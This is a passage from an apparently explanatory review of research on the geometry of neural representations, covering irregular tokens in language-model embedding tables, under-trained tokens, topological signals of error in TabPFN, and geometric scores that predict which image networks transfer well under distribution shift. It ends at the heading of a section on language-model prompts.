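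For 100 test words, the score correlated at 0.424 with the number of meanings people had identified, so it accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. Of the neighbourhood sizes reported, 50 neighbours gave the highest correlation and 10 gave none. For 62,049 words in the dictionary database WordNet, the correlation was only 0.085, which the researchers attributed to poorer vectors for most of these words and to WordNet's very fine distinctions between senses. The score was unrelated to word frequency, so it does not simply pick out rare words.

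These were static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. The researchers expected the effect to be weaker in models that compute each word's vector from its context. But a language model's token embedding table is also static, so the argument about "mole" applies to it.

### Testing the neighbourhood of a token

In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) graphed count against radius for tokens in GPT-2, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Many of the lines had "knees" where the slope changed. They took the knees as evidence that each vocabulary consists of pieces with different dimensions, but did not test whether the changes in slope could be due to chance.

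The 2025 study by Robinson and colleagues added such a test. For each token, the test sorts the distances to all other tokens, estimates the slope over different ranges of radius, and checks whether the slope changes significantly. The test rejects the hypothesis that the token's neighbourhood is a smooth manifold if the change has a p-value below 0.001.

The study also tests a looser hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. A long ribbon 1 centimetre wide is a simple example. Its base is the line along its length, and its fibres are the short lines across it, which all have the same shape. Within a few millimetres of a point in the middle, the ribbon looks two-dimensional, so doubling the radius quadruples the number of points inside it. At a radius of 10 centimetres, the ribbon looks like a line, so doubling the radius only doubles that number. In language, the base might represent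 differences in meaning and the fibres might represent noise.

In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows, but it can't rise. A significant rise therefore rejects both the manifold and fibre bundle hypotheses, while a significant fall rejects only the manifold hypothesis. In GPT-2, the line for "#" was nearly straight, with a slope of about 53. The line for "¢" bent at a radius of about 3.9. The line for "$" changed slope at 3.8 and again at 4.0, where it became steeper. These three tokens illustrate the method, but none of them met the 0.001 significance threshold.

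| Model | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 of 50,257 tokens | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 33 of 32,016 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 of 32,016 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54 of 50,254 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

In every model, the test rejected the manifold for about one token in a thousand. A rejection can mean any kind of singularity or just a sharp bend. On a smooth surface the slope can change once the radius exceeds the reach, so the researchers had to keep the radius below it. They could only estimate the reach by inspecting the graphs of a random sample of tokens.

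Uneven density is another possible cause, because it can raise estimates of local dimension even on a flat sheet. The 2024 paper assumed that tokens are spread roughly evenly over their surface.

### How many rejections would chance produce?

With a threshold of 0.001 for each token, about one token in a thousand should fail the test by chance even if every neighbourhood is smooth. The test rejected 68 tokens in GPT-2 (50 expected by chance), 33 in Llemma (32 expected), 40 in Mistral (32 expected) and 54 in Pythia (50 expected). The number of rejections is therefore weak evidence that the vocabularies contain irregular points.

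The size of the p-values is better evidence. If they were due to chance, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.001. The next table counts the published p-values for all four models together.

| p-value | Rejections | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00001 | 18 | 1.6 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 81 | 66 |
| 0.0005 to 0.001 | 66 | 82 |

Chance can't explain so many very small p-values, but most of the other rejections could be false alarms. A strict correction, which divides a 5 per cent threshold by the vocabulary size, leaves seven tokens: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia.

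This comparison assumes that the published figures are uncorrected p-values for single tokens. The researchers write that the smallest ones account for multiple testing, but they don't name a correction. If they had already corrected every value for the size of the vocabulary, the rejections would be much stronger evidence. The comparison also assumes that the test is well calibrated. Each count includes all the tokens in the smaller counts, so treating successive counts as independent would make the p-values too small. Running the test on artificial points from a smooth surface would show how often it rejects by mistake.

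### Short vectors near the origin

The variation in estimated dimension from token to token gave Robinson and colleagues another reason, besides the rejected tokens, to doubt that the vocabulary forms a single manifold. At small radii, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens had estimated dimensions between 20 and 531.

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces most of this variation to tokens whose vectors are unusually short. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two vectors in unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If each has length 1, they are about 1.41 apart, but each is only 1 from the origin. Most tokens are therefore closer to a cluster of very short vectors near the origin than to other ordinary tokens.

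All the vectors in this cluster are also at nearly the same distance from a given token, so they enter the count almost together. If the count goes from 1 to 100 while the radius grows by 1 per cent, the slope is about 460. An analyst would read this as a dimension of 460, although the surface may have far fewer.

Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, then removed the 10% of the vocabulary with the shortest vectors and ran it again.

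| Result for 4,000 GPT-2 tokens | Full vocabulary | Without the shortest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Median dimension, small radius | 507 | 41 |
| Tokens with a small-radius dimension above 300 | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension, large radius | 46 | 57 |
| Tokens at which the test rejects the manifold | 3 | 2 |

The very high dimensions disappeared, so they were not a property of the tokens themselves. Quemy also estimated dimension in separate regions of the embedding tables of eleven models, including recent ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-4.7. With the short vectors removed, regions of the same table differed in dimension by only about 10 per cent. Each region contains hundreds of tokens, so this doesn't rule out a few irregular tokens, but it removes much of the evidence that dimension varies widely across a vocabulary.

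The number of rejections hardly changed. Quemy does not explain the remaining ones, but they may be due to chance. At the published threshold, we would expect about four rejections among 4,000 tokens even if every neighbourhood were smooth, and there were three.

In response to the original result, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) drops the assumption of one manifold for all tokens and assumes only that a smooth surface approximates the data in each small neighbourhood. This weaker assumption works for most tokens on either reading of the test, but it would fail for exactly the tokens the test rejects.

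### From irregular tokens to unstable answers

A singularity in the embedding table would matter little if later layers smoothed it out. Robinson and colleagues give conditions under which this does not happen. Let ℓ be the number of dimensions of the embedding space and w the length of the context window in tokens. Let d be the dimension of some smooth manifold that contains all the tokens, and m the number of output tokens one collects. If

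2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

then a generic transformer carries the space of possible prompts into the space of outputs without tearing it or gluing parts of it together. A pinch point or a change of dimension therefore survives.

For GPT-2, ℓ is 768 and w is 1,024. With the small-radius median of 389 as d, the lower limit is 2 × 1,024 × 389 / 768, or 1,037.3. That requires 1,038 tokens, more than the window allows, so the theorem doesn't apply. With the large-radius median of 14, 38 tokens are enough. For Mistral 7B, ℓ and w are both 4,096, so the lower limit is 2d. That means 97 tokens with the small-radius median of 48 and 13 with the large-radius median of 6, both well within the window.

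These calculations depend on d, and the median is a lenient choice because the manifold has to contain every token, and half of them have a higher dimension. Mistral would still meet the condition at its upper-quartile dimension of 220, which requires 441 tokens. Quemy's correction matters more for GPT-2. With a small-radius dimension of 41, the number of tokens needed drops from 1,038 to 110, so the theorem could apply after all.

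Even then, the model's answers are not necessarily unstable. "Generic" means that exceptions are rare, in a technical sense, among all smooth functions, but a trained transformer is not a random choice from that set and could be an exception. More importantly, the mapping in the theorem is continuous, so small enough changes in the input vectors still produce small changes in the output probabilities. The theorem describes the shape of the set of outputs and does not imply that the probabilities change more near a singularity.

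Robinson and colleagues point out that interpolation and extrapolation become unreliable where a surface bends sharply, and they expect the same near a singularity. They derived the instability of responses from this argument and did not measure it. A direct test would compare pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one containing an irregular token and the other an ordinary token of similar frequency. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) already lists singularities as a possible cause of hallucinations, even without such a test.

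The closest experiment on a model's responses is slightly older than the test. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, gave Llemma 7B each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt. They recorded the three highest token probabilities at each of 30 positions in the response, giving 90 numbers per token. From these numbers alone, they estimated the local dimension around each token and compared it with the local dimension around the same token in the embedding table.

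The dimensions of the token embeddings and the responses agreed fairly well at large radii, where the typical dimension is about 10. The responses did not reproduce the much higher dimension at small radii, which the researchers think is mostly noise. So the layout of the embedding table affects what the model produces, and nearby tokens tend to get similar responses. The results also suggest that irregularities at small radii affect responses less than those at large radii. But a match in dimension does not show whether answers change when someone rewords a question, or whether they are wrong.

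### Rare and under-trained tokens

Some tokens do make language models behave strangely, for the simpler reason that training barely adjusted their vectors. Developers often build a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that is common in the first may hardly occur in the second. GPT-2's vocabulary, for instance, includes fragments of usernames such as "TheNitrome". When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may produce garbled or invented text.

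Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, search for these tokens in two steps. They first rank the vocabulary by a property of the vectors, which in many models is the length of the input vector. This length stays small or shrinks if training rarely uses the vector. They then test candidates from the ranking with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce an ordinary token. If the model gives a candidate a probability below 1 per cent, they count it as under-trained.

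In the open model OLMo 7B, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed the second step, and 175 of those were among the 993 ranked most suspicious. A very simple geometric measure can thus predict failure for particular tokens. The failure is narrow, however, because the model is only unable to produce a given token, and most ordinary prompts contain no such tokens.

If the irregular tokens were also under-trained, under-training could explain any strange responses to them without singularities. The counts are superficially similar for two models. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2 model and 53 in a version of Mistral 7B, compared with 68 and 40 rejected tokens. But in a Pythia model about the same size as the tested one, they found only 14, compared with 54 rejected tokens.

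The under-trained tokens look quite different from the rejected ones. In GPT-2, the under-trained tokens include "InstoreAndOnline", "externalToEVA" and "RandomRedditor", while the rejected tokens include "playground", "nuance", "Disney" and "Malaysian". In Pythia, "FFIRMED" is under-trained, while "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman" are rejected. None of the published examples of under-trained tokens for these models is on the list of rejected tokens. Those examples are only a selection, and a few rejected tokens in Mistral, such as a control character and a single raw byte, could well be under-trained. But lack of training probably doesn't explain most of the list.

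Neglect during training better explains part of what Quemy found. Of 97 GPT-2 tokens that had failed a prompt test like Land and Bartolo's, 50 were among the 10% of the vocabulary with the shortest vectors, compared with about 10 expected by chance. But not all short vectors belong to neglected tokens. In GPT-2, more frequent tokens tend to have shorter vectors, and in two small Pythia models, training had moved the short vectors as far from their starting points as the rest.

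Robinson and colleagues favour multiple meanings as one cause. They mention "affect" and "monitor", which can be nouns or verbs, and the fragment "aunder", which can become "launder", a verb used for both clothes and money. But many English words have several senses, so a random list of tokens would also include examples, and "Malaysian" and "laughable" are not obviously ambiguous. The explanation would need evidence that rejected tokens have more senses than other tokens of similar frequency.

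Llemma and Mistral provide a partial check because, according to Robinson and colleagues, they have identical sets of tokens. If ambiguity or rarity made a token irregular, some of the same tokens should be irregular in both models, but no legible token is on both lists. The researchers conclude that each model's training produces its own pattern of irregularities. Lists made up mostly of false positives would probably not overlap either, since two random selections of 33 and 40 tokens from 32,016 would rarely share one.

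### Smooth hidden states above an irregular vocabulary

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that the curvature of representations in six models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, is consistent with a smooth manifold whose dimension is 1 to 3 per cent of the surrounding space's.

One study tests for irregular points in the embedding table, while the other measures curvature in hidden states from the first layer onwards. "Mole" has a single position in the embedding table, but later layers can move it to different positions depending on whether the sentence is about gardens or spies. The pinch could disappear in those layers. The 2026 paper describes the two findings as complementary.

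But they are not entirely compatible, because the paper's formal hypothesis also places the token embeddings on a smooth manifold at layer 0. A manifold that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points, so the disagreement is about how much bending to allow. Robinson and colleagues' theorem implies that many transformers would preserve singularities, but only in a long series of outputs taken together. The hidden state at a single position can lose information that the whole series retains, so smooth hidden states don't contradict the theorem.

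A typical curvature value is also a poor way to find exceptions, because an average over all points might look smooth even if one point in a thousand were singular. Robinson and colleagues note that their test works on any set of points, so one could apply it to hidden states to see whether rejections become rarer from layer to layer.

### Topological complexity and errors in TabPFN

*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) compares irregular structure in representations with measured errors. The model is TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. It takes labeled and unlabeled rows in a single input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

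The study generated artificial tables from six shapes: a warped circle, a torus, a sphere, two linked rings, a trefoil knot and a swiss roll. It made the task harder in six steps by adding noise or irrelevant columns, warping the shape, or bringing its parts closer together. Each step had five random versions, for a total of 30 tables per shape.

At each of TabPFN's 12 layers, they linked every representation to its four nearest neighbours. They then tracked the resulting graph's separate pieces, and the loops its links form around gaps, from layer to layer. They measured loop activity by adding up the number of layers each loop lasts. The table shows this measure's rank correlation with the share of labels that TabPFN got wrong.

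| Shape | Correlation of loop activity with error |
|---|---|
| Linked rings | 0.83 |
| Sphere | 0.61 |
| Warped circle | 0.59 |
| Swiss roll | 0.43 |
| Torus | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Trefoil knot | −0.47 |

For five of the six shapes, tables with more loop activity had more errors, although the torus result could be due to chance. For the sixth, the trefoil knot, tables with more loop activity had fewer errors. Hu and Ghelichi suggest that TabPFN fails on the knot by collapsing its representation into something simpler instead of making it more complicated. The reversal disappeared at three harder levels. A warning system that treats high loop activity as a sign of trouble would rank the knotted tables in the wrong order at moderate difficulty, and a user wouldn't normally know the shape of the data.

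Because all six shapes are smooth manifolds before noise is added, the errors don't require a singularity in the underlying data. The swiss roll has no loops, so the loops in its representations must come from noise or the network.

The correlations are much higher in a larger experiment on the warped circle, with 5,000 unlabelled rows per table and nine levels of difficulty. The number of separate pieces that appeared across the layers had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of rows on which TabPFN disagreed with the best possible label. But the number of pieces also had a correlation of 0.94 with the level of difficulty, which the researchers had set. More noise breaks up the representations and raises the error rate, and this alone could produce the correlation between pieces and errors. Testing whether the number of pieces predicts errors beyond the effect of difficulty would require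 comparing tables with the same level of difficulty.

The number of rows can change the direction of a result. The total lifetime of long-lasting loops rose with difficulty with 300 unlabelled rows (0.79) but fell with 5,000 (−0.87). Hu and Ghelichi explain that sparse data mostly produce accidental loops, which become more common with noise, while dense data reveal the circle's real loop, which noise destroys. A threshold set on small tables could therefore give the opposite warning on large ones.

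Each score also describes a whole table, so it can't identify which rows TabPFN gets wrong. The researchers propose using the score to decide whether to trust the model on a new dataset, but acknowledge they would first have to test it on real data.

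## Geometry as a predictor of which models fail under distribution shift

People usually choose the trained model with the highest accuracy on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. But two models that do equally well on those data can differ widely on data from elsewhere. Several teams have therefore looked for a geometric score for whole models, rather than single inputs, that predicts this difference before anyone has seen the new data.

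### Dimension and curvature on familiar data

Earlier research dealt with the easier case of new images from the same source. Ansuini and colleagues reported in 2019 that the intrinsic dimension of an image classifier's representations rises over the first layers and then falls. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify test images more accurately. They also suspected that the representations in the last layers lie on a strongly curved surface, because a flat space had to have many more dimensions than the surface itself to capture the data.

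Kaufman and Azencot tested this suspicion by estimating curvature from near-copies of each image. In VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average curvature rose steeply in the first layers, stayed about level through most of the network, and rose sharply again at the output. In untrained VGG networks, average curvature dropped almost to zero in the last layers, so the final rise comes from training.

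They turned this final rise into an indicator of accuracy by dividing the difference in curvature between the last two layers by the average curvature over all layers. Networks with a larger value were more accurate, and the value grew during training as accuracy improved. It was 14, 14 and 13 for a ResNet-50 trained with three methods of preventing overfitting, and 8 for the same network trained without any.

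The number of classes alone could explain some of the evidence for this indicator. Kaufman and Azencot trained six networks on the first 10, 20 and so on up to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and found that the indicator correlated with accuracy across these subsets. But an output layer normally has one number per class, and their measure falls as a layer gets wider. For a five-dimensional surface, the same total bending gives an average 19 times smaller with 100 classes than with 10, because it is averaged over 95 perpendicular directions instead of 5. Accuracy also tends to fall as classes are added, because there are more ways to be wrong. The comparison of ResNet-50 networks avoids this problem, but it involves only four networks.

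### Measuring how easily classes separate

For data from new classes, the most extensive test comes from Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They study class manifolds in the last hidden layer, and start from how easily a flat cut can separate two of these clouds. Suppose one projects both clouds onto a random subspace and keeps reducing its number of dimensions. At some point the projected clouds overlap too much to separate. The critical dimension, N, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat cut still works at least half the time. Their theory splits it into three measures:

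N = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)].

P is the number of classes being compared, which is two in their experiments. D is the effective dimension. If each class were a ten-dimensional ball positioned independently of the others, D would be 10. R is the effective radius, the spread of a class relative to the size of its average vector. Ψ is the effective utility, which lies between 0 and 1. It is low when a network has reduced the variation within each class without making the classes much easier to separate, and it approaches 0 as each class shrinks to a single point.

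All three come from the same calculation. For each of many random vectors, the method finds the point in each cloud that matters most for separating the classes in that direction. These anchor points play the same role as the points nearest the boundary in a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The squared length of the random vector's projection onto the space spanned by the anchor points, averaged over many random vectors, is N. Let b be the result of the same calculation using only the anchor points' deviations from their class centres, and let c be a version of b that also takes the size of the centres into account. Then

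D = b/P, R² = c/(b − c) and Ψ = c/N.

If N is 11, b is 20 and c is 10, then D is 10, R is 1 and Ψ is 0.91. Putting these back into the first formula gives 11 again, as it must for any values of b and c. So the formula divides up the critical dimension but doesn't by itself predict anything about new data.

In experiments by Chou and colleagues, networks with a lower effective dimension did worse on new classes, even though a lower effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate.

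### From CIFAR-10 to new classes

The team trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, using two training algorithms. For each pairing of design and algorithm, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starting points. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent on the test images.

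They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. They measured success under shift by that classifier's accuracy. A failure means the representation lacks information a linear classifier needs for the new classes. The original network isn't making a wrong prediction, since it has no labels for these classes.

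Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed markedly in accuracy on CIFAR-100. Effective dimension and utility, measured on CIFAR-10 images alone, predicted which networks would do better for every network design, while CIFAR-10 accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with accuracy on the new classes. The participation ratio, a simpler estimate of dimension that ignores how classes relate to one another, also predicted which would do better. It is the square of the sum of the variances in a class's perpendicular directions, divided by the sum of their squares. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. The pattern also held for larger ResNets and VGGs, and for small versions of ImageNet images.

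Chou and colleagues interpret a low effective dimension and utility as signs of overspecialisation. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them and keep few other features. This interpretation fits the results, but the team didn't test whether the compressed networks relied on such shortcuts.

Networks with random weights have very high effective dimension but generalise badly, because they haven't learned any useful features. The finding therefore applies only to trained networks with similar accuracy on familiar data. Among those networks, a low effective dimension suggests that training has discarded too much information.

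The result also failed to carry over to corrupted images. The team added noise, fog, pixelation and other defects to CIFAR-10 images, which left the classes unchanged, so the networks could use their original output layers. Accuracy on clean test images was the best predictor, though not in every case. The relation between geometry and accuracy varied with the type of corruption.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

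The PyTorch library offers two sets of trained weights, v1 and v2, for many image networks. The v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet, so most users would choose them. Chou and colleagues tested whether effective dimension and utility could be used to choose better for 20 networks. Their rule selects a set of weights only if both measures are higher for it by more than the measurement error, and otherwise makes no selection. They then trained linear classifiers on nine new tasks to see which weights worked better.

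Their rule picked the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent, against 37 per cent for ImageNet accuracy. They say the comparisons cover 15 networks and nine tasks, which would make 135, but their published results list 14 networks, which makes 126. The figure for ImageNet accuracy seems to come from all 20 networks, since 37.22 per cent matches 67 out of 180 comparisons. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right 40 times, or 32 per cent. The table breaks down the published results by task.

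| New task | Geometric rule right, out of 14 | ImageNet accuracy right, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes of food | 14 | 1 |
| Flowers | 13 | 1 |
| Cars | 12 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 11 | 4 |
| Plants and animals | 11 | 4 |
| Skin lesions | 11 | 2 |
| Textures | 9 | 6 |
| Scenes | 7 | 8 |
| Pets | 4 | 11 |

(One comparison on flowers is a tie, which counts as wrong for both.)

Choosing by ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline here because it always selects v2. Always choosing v1, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent). The geometric rule also selected v1 for 13 of the 14 networks, so its whole advantage over always choosing v1 comes from the remaining network, a Wide ResNet. For that network the rule selected v2, which was the right choice on eight tasks, while v1 was right on one.

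The comparisons aren't independent either. Eight of the 14 networks are from the RegNet family, and whatever changed between v1 and v2 probably affected all eight similarly. On the three vision transformers, the rule was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. For the largest of them, following the rule would have lost ten percentage points on plants and animals (59.6 against 69.8 per cent). For some RegNets, it would have gained even more. One reached 40.4 per cent on aircraft with v1 and 23.0 per cent with v2.

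The more elaborate measures don't seem necessary. Chou and colleagues repeated the test with the participation ratio, the average distance within a class and two other existing measures, alone and in pairs, and accuracy ranged from 62 to 76 per cent. Some of these did slightly better than effective dimension and utility. They take this as evidence that many aspects of class geometry carry information about transfer to new classes. But the same results would appear if v1 and v2 weights differed in many geometric ways at once and only one of those differences, or none, affected transfer.

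### Neighbour graphs across one training run

Hazratian and Zia studied shifts that leave the classes unchanged. They compared checkpoints, which are copies of a single network saved at different points in training. The main network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The shifted data were corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two newer collections of photographs from the same ten classes, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. For each checkpoint, they computed the average Ollivier–Ricci curvature of its class graphs from the unshifted images. A high value means linked points share neighbours.

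Hazratian and Zia added a second score, the torsion proxy, which summarises the whole graph. It is the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the links and their strengths. A graph with more alternative routes between its points tends to score higher, and they read a high score as a sign of a tangled class. For example, four points score 0.86 when they are all linked to one another and 0.41 when they are linked in a chain.

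By that reading the chain is healthier, but by curvature the fully linked group is, because its average Ollivier–Ricci curvature is 2/3 and the chain's is 0. The two scores can therefore disagree even on a very small graph, and it isn't obvious in advance which one should predict accuracy.

Hazratian and Zia found that checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature tended to be more accurate on shifted data, as they had expected. But simpler measures correlated more strongly with that accuracy.

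| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly the vectors spread over directions) | +0.93 |
| Feature norm (length of the vectors) | −0.91 |
| Torsion proxy | −0.88 |
| Heat trace (another summary of the eigenvalues) | +0.84 |
| Persistence of separate pieces within a class | −0.70 |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | +0.68 |
| CKA (a standard measure of similarity between representations) | +0.11 |

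Computing the feature norm takes one line of code and no graph. Hazratian and Zia conclude that their scores capture something norm-based measures miss, but the norm's correlation of −0.91 leaves little room for that. To show it, they would have to find checkpoints with equal norms but different accuracies and check whether curvature or torsion distinguishes them.

Strong correlations are also easy to get from checkpoints of one training run, because many properties of a network change steadily during training. If accuracy on shifted data rises throughout a run, any other quantity that rises throughout, even the number of hours since training began, has a rank correlation of 1 with it. Twenty checkpoints from one run are therefore closer to a single observation than to twenty, and the usual significance tests, which assume independent observations, make the evidence look far stronger than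 it is. The published p-value for curvature also implies about 20 checkpoints and the one for torsion about 45, so the correlations in the table may not all come from the same set.

The comparison omits accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. That accuracy was the best predictor Chou and colleagues found for corrupted images, and it takes no extra work to measure.

The team ran controls in which they shuffled the class labels, shuffled the features, or rewired the graph while keeping the number of links at each point. Each of these made the correlations of torsion and curvature with accuracy disappear or change sign, while rotating the representations mostly preserved them. The scores therefore depend on how images of the same class are arranged, and not just on the number of links. However, the controls don't address training time, since the arrangement of a class also changes steadily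 as a network learns. The sign changes after shuffling suggest that the scrambled graphs still partly reflected how long the network had trained.

A practical test was to pick one checkpoint without using any shifted data. The best checkpoint had an accuracy of 89.75 per cent and came from epoch 199 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Selecting by torsion found it, but that was apparently the last epoch, so keeping the final network would have given the same result. Selecting by curvature gave epoch 60, with an accuracy of only 71.25 per cent, despite a rank correlation of 0.68 over all the checkpoints. A combined score, torsion minus curvature after putting both on the same scale, gave epoch 160, with 86.25 per cent.

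In a second test, on corrupted pictures from Tiny ImageNet, curvature had the highest correlation with accuracy (0.85), and every score picked a checkpoint whose accuracy was within a percentage point of the best. Hazratian and Zia write that they used the same checkpoints and again computed all scores from CIFAR-10 images. If so, each score should have picked the same checkpoint as in the first test. Curvature did, but torsion picked epoch 20 instead of epoch 199, and the combined score picked epoch 60 instead of epoch 160, so the two sets of results can't both be right as described.

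The torsion values are hard to reconcile with the formula. In one connected piece of m points, the m − 1 nonzero eigenvalues add up to m, so the sum of their logarithms is below 1. A class with a torsion of 1,002, the published figure for 15 neighbours, would need more than a thousand separate pieces. The researchers may have used an unnormalised Laplacian. That wouldn't invalidate the correlations, but it would change what the score measures, because the score would also grow with the number and strength of the links.

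### Learning how to combine the scores

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) address the disagreement between torsion and curvature directly in a follow-up, *TopoGeoScore*. Their score is a weighted sum of five terms, and a lower total is meant to indicate a more robust checkpoint. The terms are torsion, curvature with its sign reversed, a measure of loops and gaps in the graph, the disagreement between torsion and curvature, and the product of the last two. They express each basic measure as a number of standard deviations from the average checkpoint.

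Suppose all the weights are 1 and the measure of loops and gaps is average, so it counts as 0. A checkpoint with torsion one standard deviation below average and curvature one above has no disagreement and scores −1 − 1 = −2. If torsion is instead one standard deviation above average, the first two terms cancel, the disagreement is 2, and the checkpoint scores 2.

The method learns the weights without any shifted data. It selects weights that keep the score stable under rotation or a little added noise, and that make the score worse when the labels or features are shuffled or the graph is rewired. This avoids choosing weights by hand, but it trains the score to distinguish intact representations from scrambled ones. That is much easier than the score's intended use, which is to predict which of two intact representations will cope better with a shift such as fog.

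Hazratian and colleagues report that the score tracks accuracy under shift, and picks nearly the best checkpoint, in their main tests. The tests extend beyond CIFAR to corrupted ImageNet pictures, a network of scientific papers whose content changes over time, and a language task. In the language task, a model learns to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and is then tested on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. This wider range makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one image collection, but checkpoints from the same run are still not independent.

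### Why compression can help or hurt

The advice from these studies seems contradictory but can be consistent, because the same variation within a class can be a nuisance in one task and essential in another. Ansuini and colleagues associated compact representations with accuracy, and Hazratian and Zia preferred checkpoints with tightly clustered classes, while Chou and colleagues warned against compression.

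A network that separates cats from dogs might describe each animal with two numbers. The first is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second is −1 for short coats and 1 for long ones. If the classifier adds the first number to the second, with a small leftover weight of 0.3 on the second, and answers "dog" when the sum is positive, it gets every animal right. But if a corruption such as blur adds 5 to the second number, the sum rises by 1.5 and it labels every cat a dog. If the network had shrunk the second number to a tenth of its size, the sum would rise by only 0.15 and the classifier would still get every cat right.

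Now suppose someone reuses the representation to tell long-haired animals from short-haired ones, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects both numbers. When the second number, which holds the coat information, is at full size, a linear classifier misclassifies 2.3 per cent of animals. Shrinking the coat information to a tenth protected the old task, but if the noise is as large as before, it raises the error rate on the new task to 42 per cent. Giving the second number ten times the weight in a new classifier doesn't help, because that magnifies the noise as well.

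The results for ImageNet weights fit this account. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so a network trained on it has to keep the details that distinguish breeds, and the more accurate v2 weights were better on pets for 11 of the 14 networks. ImageNet has few classes of aircraft, so the network needs few of the details that distinguish one airliner from another, and the v1 weights were better on aircraft for 10 of the 14. Chou and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Galanti and colleagues, which found that strongly compressed representations can work for new classes if the network has trained on enough classes with enough images. Training on more classes makes it more likely that the network has kept the details a new class requires.

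The account is plausible for corrupted images, but the evidence is weaker. Hazratian and Zia's correlations can't be separated from training time, and Chou and colleagues found no single geometric pattern across types of corruption.

Straightness matters more when the new data extend the range of a continuous quantity. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* (2025) analyses how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to striped patterns at different angles. A decoder trained on one range of angles could also read angles outside that range, and how well it did so correlated with the dimension and curvature of the surface formed by the responses. Ye's related thesis, *Towards Understanding Robust Neural Coding Through Representational Geometry* (2026), reports that lower-dimensional and straighter surfaces generalised better. PredNet, an artificial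 network trained to predict the next video frame, also developed representations of this kind.

Bending makes a linear decoder less accurate when it extrapolates, as responses to rotating stripes illustrate. Stripes look the same after a turn of 180 degrees, so the responses form a closed loop. If that loop were a perfect circle, a linear decoder fitted to a short stretch would keep measuring in the direction of that stretch while the circle curved away. Its estimate would be 4.5 per cent too small after 15 degrees of stripe rotation, which is a twelfth of the loop, and 36 per cent too small after 45 degrees. No closed loop can be straight everywhere, but a longer straight section lets the decoder extrapolate further. This benefit differs from the one in the cat and dog example, because making a circle smaller doesn't reduce these percentages.

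Training seems to compress representations when the task stays the same. Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex*, trained mice to respond to one stripe angle and ignore another. Neural responses to each angle became more compact and lower-dimensional than in untrained mice, the two sets of responses moved further apart, and a decoder could separate them more accurately. The experiment didn't involve a shift to new stimuli, so it can't show whether the compression also had drawbacks.

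Classes can also be separated without compressing them. In the formula above, suppose two classes have an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, so the critical dimension is 11.1. Cutting the effective dimension to 4 lowers the critical dimension to 4.4. Moving the class centres apart until the radius is 0.5 also lowers it to 4.4, but keeps all ten dimensions of variation within each class. Human vision may rely more on the distance between centres. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that this distance accounted for the differences in classification accuracy between brain regions. *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex* reports that the artificial networks that best predict human brain responses have high-dimensional class manifolds that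 are still well separated.

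## Confounders, baselines and a worked test on language-model prompts

Few studies have measured density, curvature and local dimension on the same prompts and compared all three with the same set of errors. Cassim, Yun and Perez did this for ten language models in *When the Manifold Bends, the Model Lies*, a 2025 course project that was not peer reviewed. It is a useful worked example because it includes null results, robustness checks and limitations, and reports enough numbers for readers to check many of its conclusions.

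### Four scores for 449 prompts

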